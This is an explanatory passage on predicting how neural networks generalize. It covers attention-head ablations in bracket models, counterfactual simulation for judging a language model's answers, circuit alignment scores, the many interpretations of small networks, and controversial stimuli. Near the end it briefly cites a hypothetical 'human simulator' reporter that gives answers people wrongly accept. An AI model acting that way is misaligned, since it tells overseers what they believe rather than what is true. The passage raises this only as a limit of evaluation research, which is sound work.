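An attention head can predict that a model will follow the nesting rule without helping the model apply it. To test whether the heads help, Li and colleagues forced every head in the bracket models to spread its attention evenly. The effect depended on which of two types of head a model had. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to characters where the balance is negative. Sign-matching heads do so only if the balance is also negative at the end of the string, and otherwise attend more to the other characters.

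Evening out the attention made models with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less on new strings, as expected, but made models with sign-matching heads follow it more. So although the presence of sign-matching heads predicts that a model will follow the nesting rule, the heads themselves made models follow it less. This may be because all the new strings end with a balance of zero, which causes sign-matching heads to direct attention away from the characters that break the rule.

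This result depends on classifying the heads by how they behave on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on new ones. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, evening out the attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. In the question-forming models, removing the heads that predicted the main-clause rule made almost no difference.

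A head can therefore be a useful marker without being a cause, much as geneticists can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without assuming that hair colour affects pain. But a marker is less reliable than a cause, because a change in training method might produce models that have the head but not the rule.

The experiment also showed a weakness in ablation tests. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

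### Forecasting a language model's errors

A developer usually has one large model rather than 270 small ones, and wants to know which of its answers to trust. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) worked on this problem with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one of their five tasks, the model must decide whether an item's price falls within a given range. The obvious way is to check that the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one, and earlier research had located where the model represents the results of these comparisons.

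Their method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has followed the procedure on a new question. Suppose the model has correctly answered that $7 lies between $5 and $10, and the new question asks whether 12 lira lies between 3 and 8 lira. The researchers run the model on the old question again, but replace the activations that represent the upper-limit comparison with those from the new question. If the model made that comparison correctly on the new question, its answer to the old one should change from yes to no. They repeat the test with several old questions. The more often the model gives the expected answer, the more likely they judge its answer to the new question to be correct.

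Replacing dollar signs with lira signs lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. The researchers then tested how well different methods could distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones, scoring them on the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Basis of the forecast | Familiar price questions | Questions in lira |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its first few words | 0.79 | 0.63 |
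| A probe trained to recognize correct answers | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The probe was the best of the three on familiar questions, but it lost most of its predictive value when the currency changed. It had apparently learned to rely on a cue in the model's activations, just as a classifier can rely on a cue in a photograph. Reading a model's internals therefore does not protect against underdetermination if the tool that reads them is itself trained.

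Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. It was strongest where researchers understood the mechanism. In a task of identifying which person in a sentence receives something, it scored 0.997 after the names were changed to another language, compared with at most 0.77 for the model's confidence in its answer. It was weaker where researchers knew only part of the mechanism, as in an instruction-following task with longer prompts, where it scored 0.86 and the model's confidence scored 0.93.

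Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably signal whether those answers are right. This is compatible with the finding that sign-matching heads predict a rule without supporting it. Researchers can sort many models by rule using any trace that tends to accompany the rule, but to judge one answer from one model, they need to know whether that answer came from the right computation.

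The method also must run the model on the new question, so it can flag a doubtful answer but cannot forecast behaviour in advance. It does not identify which rule the model followed when it went wrong. It also requires researchers to describe the correct procedure and locate it inside the model. Dalton's mostly unsuccessful attempts to change a carry inside Olmo-3 suggest that this can be difficult even for addition.

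### Ranking image classifiers by their circuits

Developers often face a third problem, which lies between these two. They must choose among several trained models before they have any examples of the new inputs. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 image classifiers that differed in architecture and training method. One of its datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. The classifiers trained on three of these styles and had to generalize to the fourth.

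The researchers extracted the circuit that each classifier used for each kind of object in each training style. A classifier that uses much the same circuit for dogs in photographs and cartoons seems more likely to recognize a dog in a sketch. It should also use different circuits for dogs and horses. The circuit alignment score combines the two requirements:

score = average similarity of same-class circuits − average similarity of different-class circuits

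If the dog and horse circuits have an average similarity of 0.75 to themselves across styles and 0.25 to each other, the score is 0.50.

On PACS, ranking the models by circuit alignment gave a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on the unseen style. Ranking them by accuracy on held-out images in the training styles, which takes far less effort, gave 0.73, and ranking them by the similarity measure CKA gave 0.58. On DomainNet, a harder dataset with 345 kinds of object, the correlation was 0.79 for circuit alignment and 0.62 for accuracy on the training styles. Another circuit-based method reached 0.98 on PACS, but it used examples of the unseen style.

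The score depends on having training data in varied styles. With only one style, circuits cannot be compared across styles, and the correlation dropped to between about 0.39 and 0.52 on the study's three datasets. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a classifier with perfect accuracy in every style must keep its circuits stable and distinct. For imperfect classifiers, they assume that better circuit alignment goes with better accuracy, which their experiments support. They also warn that a high score does not show that any particular answer is correct. Nor does it show that a classifier generalizes as people do, because the score predicts how many labels the classifier gets right, not whether it makes the mistakes that people make.

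### Many explanations for one network

These methods would be easier to trust if each network had a single correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this is so on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. This can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or checking for each input whether it is true while the other is false.

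The researchers found 85 different circuits within this network that reproduced its answers perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logical steps. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that behaved as each algorithm required when they changed the network's internal values. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

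As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four tasks. Large language models learn many tasks, so they may have fewer interpretations for each part than their size suggests, but nobody can search these models exhaustively to find out.

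Tests on a network's internals, like tests of its behaviour, can therefore fit several algorithms. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who wants only to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. If all 85 circuits gave the same answers on every input that will come up, a developer could use any of them.

Explanations that agree on the inputs researchers used to test them may disagree on others. The bracket models are a likely example. A description that left out their attention patterns would have seemed nearly perfect on familiar strings, but it would have been badly wrong about new ones for many of the models.

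### Choosing inputs on which models disagree

Researchers can also look for inputs on which two models behave differently, without examining their internals. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) created images that two networks classify differently, then asked people what they saw (*Controversial stimuli*). People cannot agree with both networks, so every such image counts against at least one of them as a model of human vision.

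To make an image that network A sees as a 7 and network B as a 3, the researchers start with random noise and adjust the pixels to increase

score = min[p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)]

where p_A(7) is the probability A gives to the image containing a 7. The networks rate each digit separately, so these probabilities need not add up to 1. If A gives 95% to a 7 and 10% to a 3, while B gives 90% to a 3 and 20% to a 7, the score is 0.80. Taking the minimum means that a high score requires both networks to be confident in their own answer and to reject the other's. The researchers aimed for at least 0.75.

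"Controversial stimuli: Pitting neural networks against each other as models of human cognition" (Golan et al., 2020) compared nine networks that recognize handwritten digits. It used 20 images for each of the 36 pairs of networks, made so that the two networks would confidently assign the same image to different digits, along with 100 ordinary digits. Thirty people rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. When both networks in a pair were ordinary classifiers, the images often looked meaningless to people, which counted against both networks. The network that best predicted human ratings had learned what images of each digit look like, rather than only how to tell the digits apart, but it did not fully account for people's ratings.

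*Controversial stimuli* covers only small pictures, but the method also works for language. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) describes an experiment in which people judged which of two sentences was more probable, using pairs on which two language models disagreed. The results showed that some models matched human judgements better than others that had otherwise seemed equally close.

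Finding such inputs normally requires running several models, but one model's representations may be enough to identify likely candidates. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, trained a small network to take one vision model's representation of a picture and predict how much other models would agree about which pictures are most similar to it. The predictions correlated with the measured agreement at 0.70 to 0.77. However, the network predicts differences in representations, which do not always lead to different answers.

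For the bracket models, testing on chosen inputs is much simpler than interpreting attention. Only one in 11 strings with ten opening and ten closing brackets is properly nested, so a tester who thought to try such strings at random would almost immediately find one that separates the nesting rule from the counting rule. The tester would also find the first-symbol rule, which Li and colleagues discovered from the models' answers rather than their attention patterns. A forecast that only distinguished nesting from counting would have misclassified the models that follow it.

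Golan and colleagues' method needs models that have learned the rival rules, though nobody has to name those rules in advance. If every available model makes the same mistake, as the copies of BERT did with passive sentences, comparing the models will not reveal it.

The method also requires people who can judge the answers. In the diamond example, the two reporters give different answers only when people are mistaken about what happened, so the people watching the video would judge the human simulator's answer correct. Evidence from inside the model would be most valuable in such cases, but researchers have so far tested these forecasts on brackets, grammar, prices and pictures, where they already knew the right answers.
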